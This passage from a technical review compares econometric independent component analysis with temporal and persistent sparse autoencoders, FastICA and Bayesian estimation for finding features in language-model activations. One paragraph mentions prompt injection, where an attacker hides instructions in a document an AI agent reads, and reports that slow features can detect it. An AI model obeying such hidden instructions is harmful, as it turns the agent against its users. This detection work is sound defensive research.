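To see how far real activations depart from the prior, they measured Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on text from the Pile, a large public corpus. For the number of dimensions in use at a given position, they compared unit-length activations x and x′ from different texts:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{E[(x^\top x')^2]}.$$

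If the activations spread their energy evenly over k perpendicular directions, this measure equals k. It rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly flat after the researchers shuffled the positions within each text. Their model of it keeps the dictionary of directions fixed and lets only the feature strengths change, so the growth is compatible with one mixing matrix for all positions. But the growth does mean that a sample pooled over positions mixes different source distributions.

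The similarity between an activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier also changed with position. This is a problem for using the economists' regression unchanged, because its fixed Φ matrices assume that the relation between past and present stays the same.

The preceding 500 activations accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance of the current one, x_t. This figure comes from projecting x_t onto the space that the earlier activations span. The 500 weights are chosen to fit x_t itself, so the figure does not measure how well x_t can be forecast. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, even 500 random directions would capture about 22 percent of the variance of a vector with no preferred direction. The measured share is far larger, but an economist's regression would probably explain less, because its weights must be fixed before x_t is known.

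### Temporal Feature Analysis and the economist's residual

Lubana and colleagues turned these findings into a method, Temporal Feature Analysis, which writes each activation as

$$x_t = D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}.$$

Both parts use the same dictionary D. An attention module combines earlier activations to form the predictable code z_p, and a sparse autoencoder encodes what is left as the novel code z_n. Only the novel code has a sparsity constraint.

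They trained it on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. On web text it explained 79 percent of the variance, the same as the best standard SAE. A version with only the predictive module explained 40 percent on web text and 29 percent on stories. In the full model, the predictable part made up about 80 percent of the reconstruction's length, but by itself it explained only 17 percent of the variance, compared with 66 percent for the novel part. The predictable part is large but changes slowly, so most of the change from token to token is in the novel part.

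The split resembles a vector autoregression in outline, but most of the details differ.

| | Vector autoregression | Temporal Feature Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Past used | The last p quarters | All earlier tokens in the text |
| Weights on the past | The same matrices in every quarter | Attention weights that change at every token |
| Use of the present observation | None in the prediction | Helps to choose the weights |
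| Relation between prediction and remainder | Uncorrelated over the sample | Nearly perpendicular as vectors |
| Uniqueness | One least-squares solution | Depends on the training run |
| Treatment of the remainder | ICA or economic restrictions | Sparse autoencoder |

Temporal Feature Analysis's use of the current activation matters most for ICA. The current activation serves as the attention query, which the module compares with earlier activations to decide which of them to use. Suppose a rare name appears for the second time and nothing in the preceding sentence suggests it. The module can use the name to look up its first appearance and then count much of the second as predictable. An autoregression, which uses only earlier activations, would leave that unpredicted information in the residual. The novel code can therefore lack information that the context contained but did not predict.

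The split also depends on how training goes, because the two parts compete to explain the same activation. In some Llama runs, the novel part suddenly became dominant, until the researchers changed its sparsity rule. At a layer about 81 percent of the way through Llama, the predictable part never became dominant. The researchers suggest separate training terms that would make the predictable part reconstruct the activation alone and the novel part reconstruct only the remainder. This would be closer to the economists' method, which completes the regression before starting the unmixing.

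Their prior treats the novel codes as independent over time, which they acknowledge may be false. ICA requires the features within one novel code to be independent of each other, and the prior does not specify whether they are.

### Persistence as a clue to the features

Economists lose little by discarding the predictable part, because the Φ matrices still describe it, but interpretability researchers who do the same may discard the features they want to study. Lubana and colleagues found that, in 50 synthetic stories, their predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while standard SAE codes showed little such structure. In chat transcripts, the predictable codes separated the user's words from the assistant's.

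Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, use persistence to sort features instead of removing it. They assume that some variables, such as topic, stay roughly constant through a text, and that others, such as part of speech, change from token to token. They reserve 20 percent of a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the slow variables. These must reconstruct the activation approximately without help, and the remaining 80 percent fill in the detail. An extra loss compares the slow codes z of adjacent tokens across a batch of N texts:

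$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)})\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(\cos(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)})\right)}.$$

The loss is small when a token's slow code resembles that of the previous token in the same text more than it resembles slow codes from other texts. A second term makes the comparison in the other direction. Without the comparison to other texts, the slow features could make the loss small by never changing.

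Bhalla and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the codes for exam questions. Classifiers trained on their features identified a question's subject, and which question a token came from, much better than those trained on standard SAE features, with little or no loss on part of speech. Learning the features requires no labels, but the researcher has to decide beforehand how many of them are slow.

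In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) leave this choice to training. They first checked that the features of standard SAEs persist by measuring how much of the rise along a feature's direction remains a given number of tokens after the feature is active. In natural documents, this signal fell roughly as the distance to the power −0.32. In a control text made of sentences from different documents, the exponent was about −0.9. At these rates, about 26 percent of the signal at distance 1 remains at distance 64 in natural text, compared with 2 or 3 percent in the control.

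Their method gives each feature j its own persistence λ_j between 0 and 1. At each token, the feature's state becomes a weighted average of its previous state, with weight λ_j, and its sparse code a for the current token, with weight 1 − λ_j. The decoder reconstructs the activation from these states. This is a first-order autoregression in which each feature's past affects only that feature, so ICA on the unadjusted series would also work. The codes a serve as the shocks, although training does not force them to be independent.

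Most features decayed quickly. On Pythia-160M the median λ was about 0.13, so the median feature carries about 13 percent of its state over to the next token. The slowest feature listed for Gemma-2-2B, for cosmology, had a λ of 0.918, so its state halves in about eight tokens unless new text renews it. The reconstruction explained 73 percent of variance on Gemma, the same as a standard SAE, and 93 percent on Pythia, one point less than a standard SAE. The Temporal SAE explained 70 percent on Gemma and 93 percent on Pythia.

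The slow features carried most of the information about topic. On Gemma, a classifier that used only the slowest 1 percent of features scored 0.80 at telling which subject a token belonged to, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A random 1 percent scored 0.56, and the whole dictionary scored 0.83. With the same recursion added to a finished standard SAE, the slowest 1 percent of features scored at most 0.56, so the slow features come from learning directions and persistence together.

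Luo and colleagues also compared their method with Temporal Feature Analysis, which explained only 62 percent of variance on Gemma despite having about a billion more parameters than their method. Lubana and colleagues had found no such deficit when they compared Temporal Feature Analysis with standard SAEs. Luo and colleagues trained on half as many tokens, and a module that large may need more data, so their comparison does not show which design is better.

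Luo and colleagues also tested whether one feature's past helps to reconstruct others. Linking each past feature to eight features with similar directions reduced the error more than linking it to eight that tend to be active nearby. They concluded that the useful information from the past lies mainly along each feature's own direction. This need not contradict the cross-feature effects of Song and colleagues, because Luo and colleagues measured what the past adds once the current activation is known, and that activation already contains much of the context. The coefficients of Song and colleagues are more relevant to ICA, where the question is whether one feature's past helps to predict another's present.

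### Which vector to use

Besides the whole activation and the context residual, a researcher can decompose a layer update. A transformer keeps a running vector at each token, and each layer adds its output, the update, to that vector. Researchers call the running vector the "residual stream", but it isn't a residual in the statistical sense. The update isn't one either, because an attention layer often adds information copied from earlier tokens.

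| Vector | What a source could represent | What the choice discards |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | The text so far and the latest token | Nothing, but past influences can mix the sources |
| Context residual | What the latest token adds | Topic, speaker and other predictable states |
| Layer update | What one layer computes at this token | Whatever earlier layers added and this layer leaves alone |

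Image generators turn noise into a picture over many steps, and *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) trains SAEs on the residuals of the transitions between steps. These SAEs reconstructed the transition residuals better than a comparison model trained without them, but fit the raw activations worse. A researcher who decomposes residuals in a language model should likewise expect the directions to account for less of the whole activation.

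How much that matters depends on the purpose of the analysis. Luo and colleagues looked for traces of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that an AI agent reads. Up to 350 tokens after the hidden text, their slow features still indicated its presence better than fast features or standard SAE features. Much of that signal would be missing from a context residual, because by then the context predicts it. The whole activation is therefore the better choice for such a task, even though the independence assumption is harder to defend. The context residual suits questions about what a particular word contributes, and it is the only one of the three options that follows the economists' reasoning.

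Running ICA on both the whole activations and the context residuals is a useful check. In the two-variable example, ICA finds the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) only when the analyst skips the regression, which shows that they come from the variables' past values. The inference is less certain with a language model, where a topic feature can also disappear from the residuals because the topic rarely changes. An analyst should look at the text on which a missing component was active before dismissing it.

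## Estimating the directions, with and without a Bayesian model

An analyst who has chosen which vectors to decompose still has to estimate the rotation R from a finite sample. FastICA, a popular algorithm, gives one estimate of each direction. A Bayesian model also shows how uncertain each estimate is, but it takes much more computation.

### FastICA

FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja describe, searches whitened data z for unit vectors w whose projections wᵀz are least Gaussian. One common way to measure non-Gaussianity is to compare the average of log cosh(wᵀz) with its value for a Gaussian variable. The algorithm has five steps.

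1. **Centre.** Subtract the sample mean from every observation.
2. **Whiten.** Multiply by V, so that the sample covariance matrix is the identity.
3. **Update.** Start from a random unit vector w and compute

$$w^{+} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t\tanh(w^\top z_t)\;-\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-\tanh^2(w^\top z_t)\right]w,$$

then divide w⁺ by its length. The function tanh is the derivative of log cosh, and 1 − tanh² is the derivative of tanh.

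4. **Orthogonalise.** Stack the current vectors as the rows of a matrix W and replace W with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W, which makes the rows perpendicular. Otherwise several searches could end at the same source.
5. **Stop** when each new vector has an inner product with the old one close to 1 or −1. If not, return to step 3.

The estimate of the mixing matrix is then V⁻¹Wᵀ.

The update is an approximate Newton step, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a step size. It converges quickly, which is easiest to see in the version that uses kurtosis, with u³ in place of tanh u. If w puts weight q_j on source j, the update changes that weight to k_jq_j³, where k_j is the source's excess kurtosis. With two Laplace sources and a starting direction 30 degrees from one of them, the error falls to 10.9 degrees after one update, 0.4 after two, and 0.00002 after three.

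Log-cosh is less sensitive to outliers than kurtosis. In a sample of a million, one value of 100 standard deviations adds 100 to the average fourth power but only 0.0001 to the average log-cosh. Like kurtosis, though, log-cosh can't distinguish certain on-off features from Gaussian ones, in its case those active on about 22.7 percent of tokens.

For Gaussian data, the two terms of the update cancel, except for a little noise in a finite sample. The algorithm rescales this noise to length one, so ICA software returns arbitrary directions for a Gaussian subspace.

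*Estimation of Independent Component Analysis Systems* (Starck, 2025) compares FastICA with two other estimators on samples of 150 observations with two sources. One matches moments up to the fourth, and the other, Starck's own, compares the characteristic function of the data with the product that independence implies. With heavy-tailed sources (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), the typical error in estimating a matrix entry whose true value was 0.71 was 0.17 for Starck's estimator, 0.22 for the moment estimator and 0.63 for FastICA. For gamma-distributed sources, the ranking was mixed.

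FastICA may not be as bad as 0.63 suggests. Its errors are large in the top entries of the two columns (0.71 and −0.50) and much smaller in the bottom entries (0.71 and 0.87). Swapping the two columns in some samples would produce this pattern, so part of the gap may come from the order of the columns rather than their estimates.

### Likelihood with an assumed source distribution

Maximum likelihood requires a density f_j for each source. Since s_t = A⁻¹u_t, the log-likelihood of the sample is

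$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log f_j(s_{jt})\;-\;T\log|\det A|.$$

The determinant accounts for how much A stretches or shrinks volume. Once the data are white and A is a rotation, the determinant is constant, and the likelihood varies only through the densities. If f_j is proportional to 1/cosh(s), maximizing the likelihood means minimizing the average log-cosh. For heavy-tailed sources, FastICA with log-cosh is therefore close to maximum likelihood with this density.

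Economists usually estimate A and the shape of each density together. *Two Gaussians, Too Many* (Junare, 2026) uses the normal-inverse Gaussian family, which allows heavy tails and skewness and has the Gaussian as a limiting case. If exactly one shock is Gaussian, its shape parameters have no unique values, but Junare proves that the estimate of A still converges to the truth with the usual normal errors. The economist doesn't need to know which shock is Gaussian.

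### A Bayesian model with t-distributed shocks

A Bayesian analysis combines the likelihood with a prior distribution for the unknowns. The result is a posterior distribution, which shows which impact matrices are plausible given the data. Kociȩcki, Matthes and Piffer (2025), in *A Unified Approach to Statistical Identification in Structural VARs*, write each shock as a Gaussian variable with a random variance:

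$$u_t = A D_t^{1/2} e_t,\qquad e_t\sim N(0,I),\qquad D_t=\mathrm{diag}(d_{1t},\dots,d_{nt}),$$

$$d_{it}\sim\text{Inverse-Gamma}\left(\frac{v_i}{2},\,\frac{v_i-2}{2}\right).$$

The shock s_{it} = √d_{it} e_{it} then has a t-distribution with v_i degrees of freedom and unit variance. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. For v_i above 4, the excess kurtosis is 6/(v_i − 4). This is 3 at six degrees of freedom, the same as for a Laplace variable, and about 0.1 at sixty.

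The changing variances are what identify A. Suppose an economist knew the residuals' covariance matrices in two periods, Σ₁ = AD₁Aᵀ and Σ₂ = AD₂Aᵀ. Then

$$\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{-1}=A\,(D_2D_1^{-1})\,A^{-1},$$

so the columns of A are the eigenvectors of a known matrix. They are unique if each shock's variance changed by a different factor. If all the variances rose in proportion, the factors would be equal and this comparison would reveal nothing about A. The same equations also cover variances that persist over time, with a different rule for d_{it}.

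Kociȩcki and colleagues approximate the posterior with a Gibbs sampler. The sampler draws one group of unknowns at a time from its distribution given the data and the current values of all the others. After many rounds, the draws behave like a sample from the whole posterior.

| Unknown | Prior | Distribution used for each draw |
|---|---|---|
| Constants and lag matrices Φ | Normal | Normal |
| Impact matrix A | Flat | Normal and gamma, after a factorisation |
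| Variances d_{it} | Inverse gamma, given v_i | Inverse gamma |
| Degrees of freedom v_i | Normal with mean 20 and variance 20, cut off at 3 and 60 | Probabilities on a fine grid |

The draws of d_{it} reduce the influence of extreme quarters. Given the current shock s_{it}, the average value of the weight 1/d_{it} is (v_i + 1)/(v_i − 2 + s_{it}²). With v_i = 6 degrees of freedom, this average is 1.75 for a shock of zero and 0.24 for a shock of five standard deviations.

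Drawing A is the hard step because its likelihood contains a determinant, which for a general matrix is a complicated polynomial in all the entries. Some economists avoided this by assuming A is triangular, but non-Gaussianity already identifies every entry, so the extra zeros are unnecessary and may be false. In an earlier Bayesian model with t-distributed shocks, Lanne and Luoto (2020) left A unrestricted and used a Metropolis-Hastings step, which proposes a random change and then accepts or rejects it. This step becomes slow as the number of variables grows.

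Kociȩcki and colleagues instead factor the inverse of the impact matrix. (They use the letter A for this inverse, so in their notation the formula is A = ΛLU.)

$$A^{-1}=\Lambda L U$$

Λ is diagonal, L is lower triangular and U is upper triangular, and both triangular matrices have ones on their diagonals. For the impact matrix from the inflation example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}
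=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac13&-\tfrac23\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac13&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ \tfrac13&1\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinants of L and U are 1, so the absolute determinant of A⁻¹ is the product of the |λ_i|, here 1/3. The rest of the log-likelihood is quadratic in each of L and U when the other factors are fixed. L and U therefore each have a normal distribution, while each λ_i² has a gamma distribution. Almost any invertible matrix has such a factorisation, and the exceptions have one after the equations are reordered, so A remains unrestricted.

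### Settling the order and signs

Reordering the n columns of A and flipping their signs gives n!·2ⁿ equivalent matrices. For a single estimate, any rule for choosing among them works. Summarizing a posterior is harder because a sampler can move between equivalent matrices. If a column keeps changing sign, its average over the draws would be close to zero, even if every draw located the column precisely up to sign.

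A fixed rule, such as Lanne and colleagues' condition on the diagonal, doesn't fully solve this. Anttonen, Lanne and Luoto (2023) explain in *Bayesian Inference on Fully and Partially Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions* that nobody knows the shape of the posterior beforehand, so the boundary of any such rule is likely to cut through the region around the version of interest.

Kociȩcki and colleagues choose a target matrix Â, for example a maximum likelihood estimate, and rearrange each draw to be as close to it as possible. They compute G = Â⁻¹A, reorder the columns to make the sum of the absolute diagonal entries as large as possible, and then flip signs to make those entries positive. For example,

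$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-0.9\\1.1&0.2\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\-0.2&1.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping the columns raises the sum from 0.3 to 2.0, and the −0.9 then needs a change of sign.

With 20 variables, there are about 2.5 × 10²⁴ versions, far too many to try one by one. But choosing the best order is a standard assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs. Kociȩcki and colleagues solved it with the Hungarian algorithm in 0.0001 seconds for 20 variables and 0.0013 seconds for 100. The target has to be informative, and their results were worse when they used the identity matrix as the target.

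This step doesn't depend on the Bayesian model. An interpretability researcher could use it to match the components from two FastICA runs, or from two samples of text, before comparing them.

### How well the sampler recovers known shocks

Kociȩcki and colleagues tested the method on simulated output and prices with six lags and 200 observations. A demand shock raised output by 0.6 and prices by 0.7 on impact. A supply shock raised output by 0.4 and lowered prices by 0.7. Both shocks had six degrees of freedom. The sampler made 25,000 draws in about eight minutes and discarded the first 5,000.

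After a change of sign for the supply shock, the posterior matched the true immediate effects. It also reproduced the delayed peak in the responses to the supply shock and the absence of one for the demand shock. Over 100 simulated datasets, the median estimates stayed close to the true responses, even when the true shocks had Laplace distributions and the model assumed t-distributions. The results are in graphs, without average errors, so they can't be compared numerically with Starck's.

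They also compared four ways of settling order and sign on ten datasets. Their method and a slower one that tries every order produced posteriors with almost no second peak. Two fixed rules, including the one from Lanne and colleagues, sometimes produced two clear peaks.

They then fitted ten US variables over the 252 quarters from 1955 to 2017. The estimated degrees of freedom fell well below the prior mean of 20 for all ten shocks, which is evidence that every shock is non-Gaussian. No shock explained more than 25% of the uncertainty in GDP forecasts at any horizon.

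An earlier study of the same data had found one dominant business-cycle shock by searching for the combination that explained the most variance. When Kociȩcki and colleagues simulated data from their own model, which has no dominant shock, that search still found one. A combination that explains a lot of variance may be a mixture of several sources, so researchers who rank activation directions by explained variance risk mistaking a mixture for a single feature.

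### Skewness and a more flexible distribution

The t-distribution is symmetric, so a model that assumes it can't use skewness. Anttonen and colleagues consider the skewed generalised t-distribution, a family with separate parameters for asymmetry and for the shape of the peak and tails. The family includes the Gaussian, Laplace and ordinary t-distributions. In practice they use the skewed t-distribution, which fixes one of the family's parameters, because it is easier to compute. Their sampler uses the gradient of the posterior to propose moves, which is much more efficient than proposing them at random when there are many unknowns.

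They measured how much the extra flexibility helped in a system with two Gaussian shocks and one non-Gaussian shock, which was skewed, heavy-tailed, changing in volatility, or all three. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimates of one of that shock's effects, whose true value was 0.3.

| Property of the non-Gaussian shock | 200 observations | 500 observations | 2,000 observations |
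|---|---|---|---|
| Skewness only | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Heavy tails only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Changing volatility only | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

With all three properties, 200 observations gave about the same precision as 500 did with only one. The error at 200 observations with only one property was nearly as large as the effect.

Skewness should matter even more for language models. An on-off feature active on 1 percent of tokens has a skewness near 10, which a symmetric density cannot represent. The t-distribution also has another problem with such a feature. Its likelihood can grow without limit as the degrees of freedom approach 2, so Kociȩcki and colleagues kept them above 3. A feature with exactly the same value at most positions would tend to push the estimated degrees of freedom towards 2.

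### Weak identification

A shock can be non-Gaussian but too close to Gaussian for the available sample to estimate its direction reliably, a problem economists call weak identification. Junare notes that the information about the angle between a nearly Gaussian shock and a Gaussian one is proportional to Tκ², where T is the number of observations and κ is the excess kurtosis. If κ is 0.45, a sample of 500 gives a value of about 100, and in simulations the usual normal approximation for the affected columns was unreliable.

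In a Bayesian model, weak identification shows up in the posterior:

- The degrees of freedom are high, or stay close to their prior.
- The distributions of some entries of A are wide.
- Several peaks remain after the analyst has settled the order and signs. Separate runs of the sampler may also settle on different peaks.

The posterior is still usable, because unidentified columns can't take arbitrary values. Anttonen and colleagues prove this from the covariance matrix alone. With shocks of unit variance, Σ = AAᵀ, and its diagonal entries are

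$$\Sigma_{ii}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_{ij}^2.$$

No single a_{ij}² can exceed the sum, so every entry lies between plus and minus the standard deviation of residual i. In the inflation example, the residual variances are 5 and 2, so entries in the first row lie within ±2.24 and entries in the second within ±1.41. The rotated matrix shown earlier has an entry of 2.23, almost at its limit.

The posterior therefore doesn't spread out to infinity, even with a flat prior on A. An economist can estimate the whole model and use the columns that the data determine, while the posterior for the other columns stays wide. With standard non-Bayesian methods, the economist would first have to find out which shocks are Gaussian or impose extra restrictions on their columns.

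The bound is too loose to be informative for a language model. It restricts every entry to between −1 and 1 in whitened coordinates, but a unit vector in 2,304 dimensions has entries of typical size 1/48, or about 0.02.

Anttonen and colleagues also suggest checking identification by simulation. They drew parameter values from the posterior of a US fiscal model, then simulated new data and re-estimated the model 1,000 times. The estimates of one effect, whose true value was 0.42, were unbiased, although the prior would have pulled them towards zero. The estimates of another entry, whose true value was 1.28, were too low by 0.38 on average, and their 90 percent intervals contained the true value only 56 percent of the time. Anttonen and colleagues attribute this to the prior on the shock's tails, which also affects the shock's scale.

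### A bootstrap check for two or more Gaussian shocks

Junare shows that testing the residuals for normality, as many economists do, is an unreliable check of identification. Each residual is a mixture of shocks, so a single strongly non-Gaussian shock can make every residual non-Gaussian, even if all the other shocks are Gaussian. In simulations with two Gaussian shocks out of three, all three residuals failed a normality test in 19 percent of samples of 150 observations and 53 percent of samples of 500. The model was unidentified, but it appeared identified more often in the larger samples. Language models have the opposite problem, because activation coordinates can look Gaussian when the features are not.

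Junare instead looks at how the estimate of A varies across artificial datasets, which are built by resampling blocks of consecutive residuals. If at most one shock is Gaussian, the likelihood has one clear peak for each choice of order and sign, and the new estimates are roughly normally distributed. If two shocks are Gaussian, the likelihood is flat along a rotation, so the estimates spread out along it and their distribution often has two peaks. A normality test on the estimates can detect this.

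The test should use only a few of the estimates at a time. Even in a well-identified model, their distribution is not exactly normal, and a test on thousands of them would detect harmless departures from normality. One of Junare's rules uses half of T^(3/5) estimates, where T is the sample size, which gives 21 estimates for a sample of 500.

The next table gives the share of simulated samples in which each method reported a problem, at a nominal error rate of 5 percent. For the residual test, a problem means that at least one residual looked Gaussian.

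| True shocks | Residual test, T = 300 | Residual test, T = 500 | Bootstrap, T = 300 | Bootstrap, T = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian, two clearly non-Gaussian | 40% | 20% | 12% | 9% |
| One Gaussian, one nearly Gaussian | 73% | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| Two Gaussian | 62% | 46% | 64% | 78% |

The bootstrap check gives too many false alarms in small samples and misses about a fifth of the failures at 500 observations, but it improves with more data. It also locates the problem when applied to single entries. In the nearly Gaussian case at 500 observations, it rejected about 6 percent of the time for the column of the strongly non-Gaussian shock and more than 40 percent for the other two columns.

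A model can pass the check even when much of its identification comes from a few observations. In Junare's application to 780 months of US data, one shock had an excess kurtosis of 26.5, which fell to 1.9 without the twelve months of 2020. Language-model components need the same scrutiny because a few unusual tokens could produce their heavy tails.

### From 252 quarters to a million tokens

For a layer of Gemma-2-2B, the mixing matrix has 2,304², or about 5.3 million, entries. A million tokens may be enough to estimate them, because each token supplies 2,304 numbers.

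| | US macroeconomic model | One layer of Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 252 quarters | 1,000,000 tokens |
| Dimensions | 10 | 2,304 |
| Entries of the mixing matrix | 100 | 5,308,416 |
| Data values per entry | 25 | 434 |

If each angle between one direction and the others has an independent error of 1/√T radians, the errors over n − 1 angles combine to about √((n − 1)/T) radians. This is about 11 degrees for the economic model and under 3 degrees for the language model, so a layer of activations is not a small sample by economists' standards.

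In practice, the data are less favourable, because tokens from the same text resemble each other and rare features appear in few tokens. A feature active on 0.01 percent of tokens is active on only 100 in a million.

High dimension also makes it easy to find spurious kurtosis. Even if all the activations were Gaussian, an analyst could choose w to lie along a single token's whitened activation. That activation has length about √n, so the token alone adds about n²/T to the average fourth power of the projections. This contribution is 0.4 for the economic model and 5.3 for the language model, and the second figure exceeds the excess kurtosis of a Laplace source. A kurtosis search on a million tokens can therefore return directions that each fit a single token. Log-cosh is much less sensitive to single tokens, and the analyst can also check whether a component keeps its kurtosis on tokens not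 used to find it.

It is unclear whether anyone has fitted a Bayesian model of this kind to a language model's activations. Liu and Han's ICA and Song and colleagues' penalized training both give point estimates of the directions, not posterior distributions. The method of Kociȩcki and colleagues would need a great deal of computation and memory at this size. It needs a variance for every source at every token, which makes 2.3 billion variances. In the form they give, the sampler would also draw all 2.65 million free entries of U together, and the covariance matrix of those entries would take up about 56 terabytes. The sampler would have to repeat this thousands of times.

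The Bayesian model could still be useful on a smaller problem. A researcher could run FastICA on the whole layer, pick perhaps twenty components that look uncertain, and fit the Bayesian model to the activations' projections onto them. If the other components are independent of these twenty, the smaller problem is also an ICA problem, of a size that economists can handle. A skewed distribution would suit this problem better than the symmetric t.

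The full bootstrap check would also take too much computation, since Junare's rule would require about 2,000 new estimates of A at a million tokens. But a researcher could run FastICA on a few resampled datasets, match the components with the Hungarian algorithm, and see which directions change. The resampling should keep whole texts together, as Junare's blocks keep neighbouring months together. Directions inside a Gaussian subspace should change from one dataset to the next, while the subspace itself stays the same. This comparison has no known error rate, and directions can also be stable when the sources are dependent. For example, the sum and difference of two features with shared quiet periods would be stable.

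## What the method finds in language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check estimated directions against, so researchers test whether people can interpret the directions and whether the directions are useful for other tasks. Some of the earlier evidence comes from word embeddings, which give each word the same vector regardless of context.

### Word embeddings and an early baseline

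Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran FastICA from the scikit-learn library on 300-dimensional embeddings. Many of the resulting axes had an obvious theme. The word "ferrari", for example, had large values on an axis whose top word was "cars" and on another whose top word was "italian".

They scored the themes by adding an unrelated word to the top five on each axis and dividing its distance from those five by the distances among them. A ratio of 1 means the added word doesn't stand out. ICA averaged 1.57, compared with 1.26 for varimax, an older rotation method, and 1.13 for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. The PCA components had unit variance, so they differed from the ICA components only by a rotation. The gain over PCA therefore comes from the step that uses non-Gaussianity.

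Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages, then used translations to pair up the axes. The pairs shared themes such as first names, ships and plants. In a test of translation from English into five languages, the right word ranked first 19 percent of the time with the paired axes, compared with 1 percent for PCA and 85 percent for a method trained on translation pairs. The ICA figure barely changed when the researchers first applied a different random linear transformation to each language, because whitening reduces any such transformation to a rotation, which ICA then undoes. Because the fits were separate, the agreement between languages suggests that the axes are not just accidents of one dataset. The axes also matched those from BERT, an earlier language model whose vectors do depend on context.

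ICA did less well in an early study of SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of direction in Pythia-70M, a small model with 512-dimensional activations. GPT-4 described each direction based on text on which it was active, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict how active the direction would be on other text. Each direction's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. In samples of 150 directions of each kind, SAE features scored far higher in the early layers than the alternatives, which included ICA, PCA and random directions. ICA was the best of these alternatives and scored about the same as the SAE at layer 4.

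The comparison wasn't quite even. Because the scikit-learn program converged slowly, Cunningham and colleagues gave it only about 4 million activations, and trained the SAEs on 5 to 50 million. An SAE feature also stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, whereas an ICA component has some value at every token. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers kept only the strongest few ICA components at each token, matching the SAE's average number of active features, but this closed just a small part of the gap.

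They also found that directions with higher kurtosis tended to have slightly higher interpretability scores. They report the correlation as 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in the table, both weak.

### Making FastICA converge

Liu and Han argue that ICA's reputation suffered from poor software. They wrote a FastICA pipeline for graphics processors and applied it to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they used a million activations from a 10,000-document sample of the Pile. By comparison, each public SAE for Gemma was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

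Liu and Han treated FastICA as converged when no direction moved by more than about 0.8 degrees per update. On raw activations, it converged within the iteration limit in only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. They made three changes to the procedure.

The first, row normalisation, divides each activation by its length before centring and whitening. Some tokens have extremely long activations. An activation's influence on the covariance matrix grows with the square of its length, so one that is 100 times the usual length counts as much as 10,000 ordinary ones.

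Normalisation leaves the feature directions alone but changes the sources:

$$\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} = A\left(\frac{s}{\lVert x\rVert}\right).$$

Normalisation divides every source at a token by the activation's length, which depends on all of them. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length one. If the first has strength 3 and the second is off, the first becomes 1 after normalisation. If the second instead has strength 4, the activation's length is 5 and the first becomes 0.6. Normalisation can therefore make independent features dependent. It can also reduce dependence when all the features at a token share a common scale, as in the economists' shared-volatility problem, because dividing by the length removes much of that scale. Liu and Han chose normalisation because it helped convergence, so their choice isn't evidence about which effect is larger.

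Their second change relaxes the stopping rule. They accept a layer with some components still moving at the iteration limit, as long as the 95th percentile of the movements is below the threshold. They keep the components above the threshold but flag them as unstable. In a full fit of GPT-2 Small, up to 38 of the 768 components could be flagged.

| Components that must be stable | Layers accepted, raw activations | Layers accepted, unit-length activations |
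|---|---|---|
| All | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 95 percent | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Most of the improvement from 2 layers to 10 came from normalisation, and the rest came from a more lenient standard. The total number of iterations also fell from 3,492 to 2,741.

As a third change, if a layer still fails, Liu and Han halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16. Standard FastICA reduces the number of components by keeping only the directions of greatest variance before the search begins, so a feature that contributes little variance may be lost.

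The algorithm can converge without giving an accurate answer. With only 1,000 normalised activations, 9 of the 12 layers met the strict convergence rule, one more than with a million. But 1,000 activations supply about 1.3 numbers for each entry of a 768-by-768 mixing matrix, far too few for a reliable estimate.

A later model card, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, lists all 26 layers at the full 2,304 components, with exactly 50 iterations each and no measure of convergence. Liu and Han have also released fits for a larger model, Qwen 3.5 9B.

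### The kurtosis of ICA, SAE and random directions

Liu and Han projected a million activations per layer onto random directions, directions from public SAEs, and ICA directions, and measured the excess kurtosis of each projection. Projections onto the 32,768 random directions per layer stayed close to Gaussian, as the central limit theorem would suggest. Projections onto the SAE directions had clearly higher kurtosis, and those onto the ICA directions had the highest in all three models.

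ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so finding them mainly confirms that the search worked. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training produced heavy-tailed directions without measuring kurtosis. It rewards only accurate reconstruction from few active features. This supports the idea that non-Gaussianity marks the directions interpretability researchers look for.

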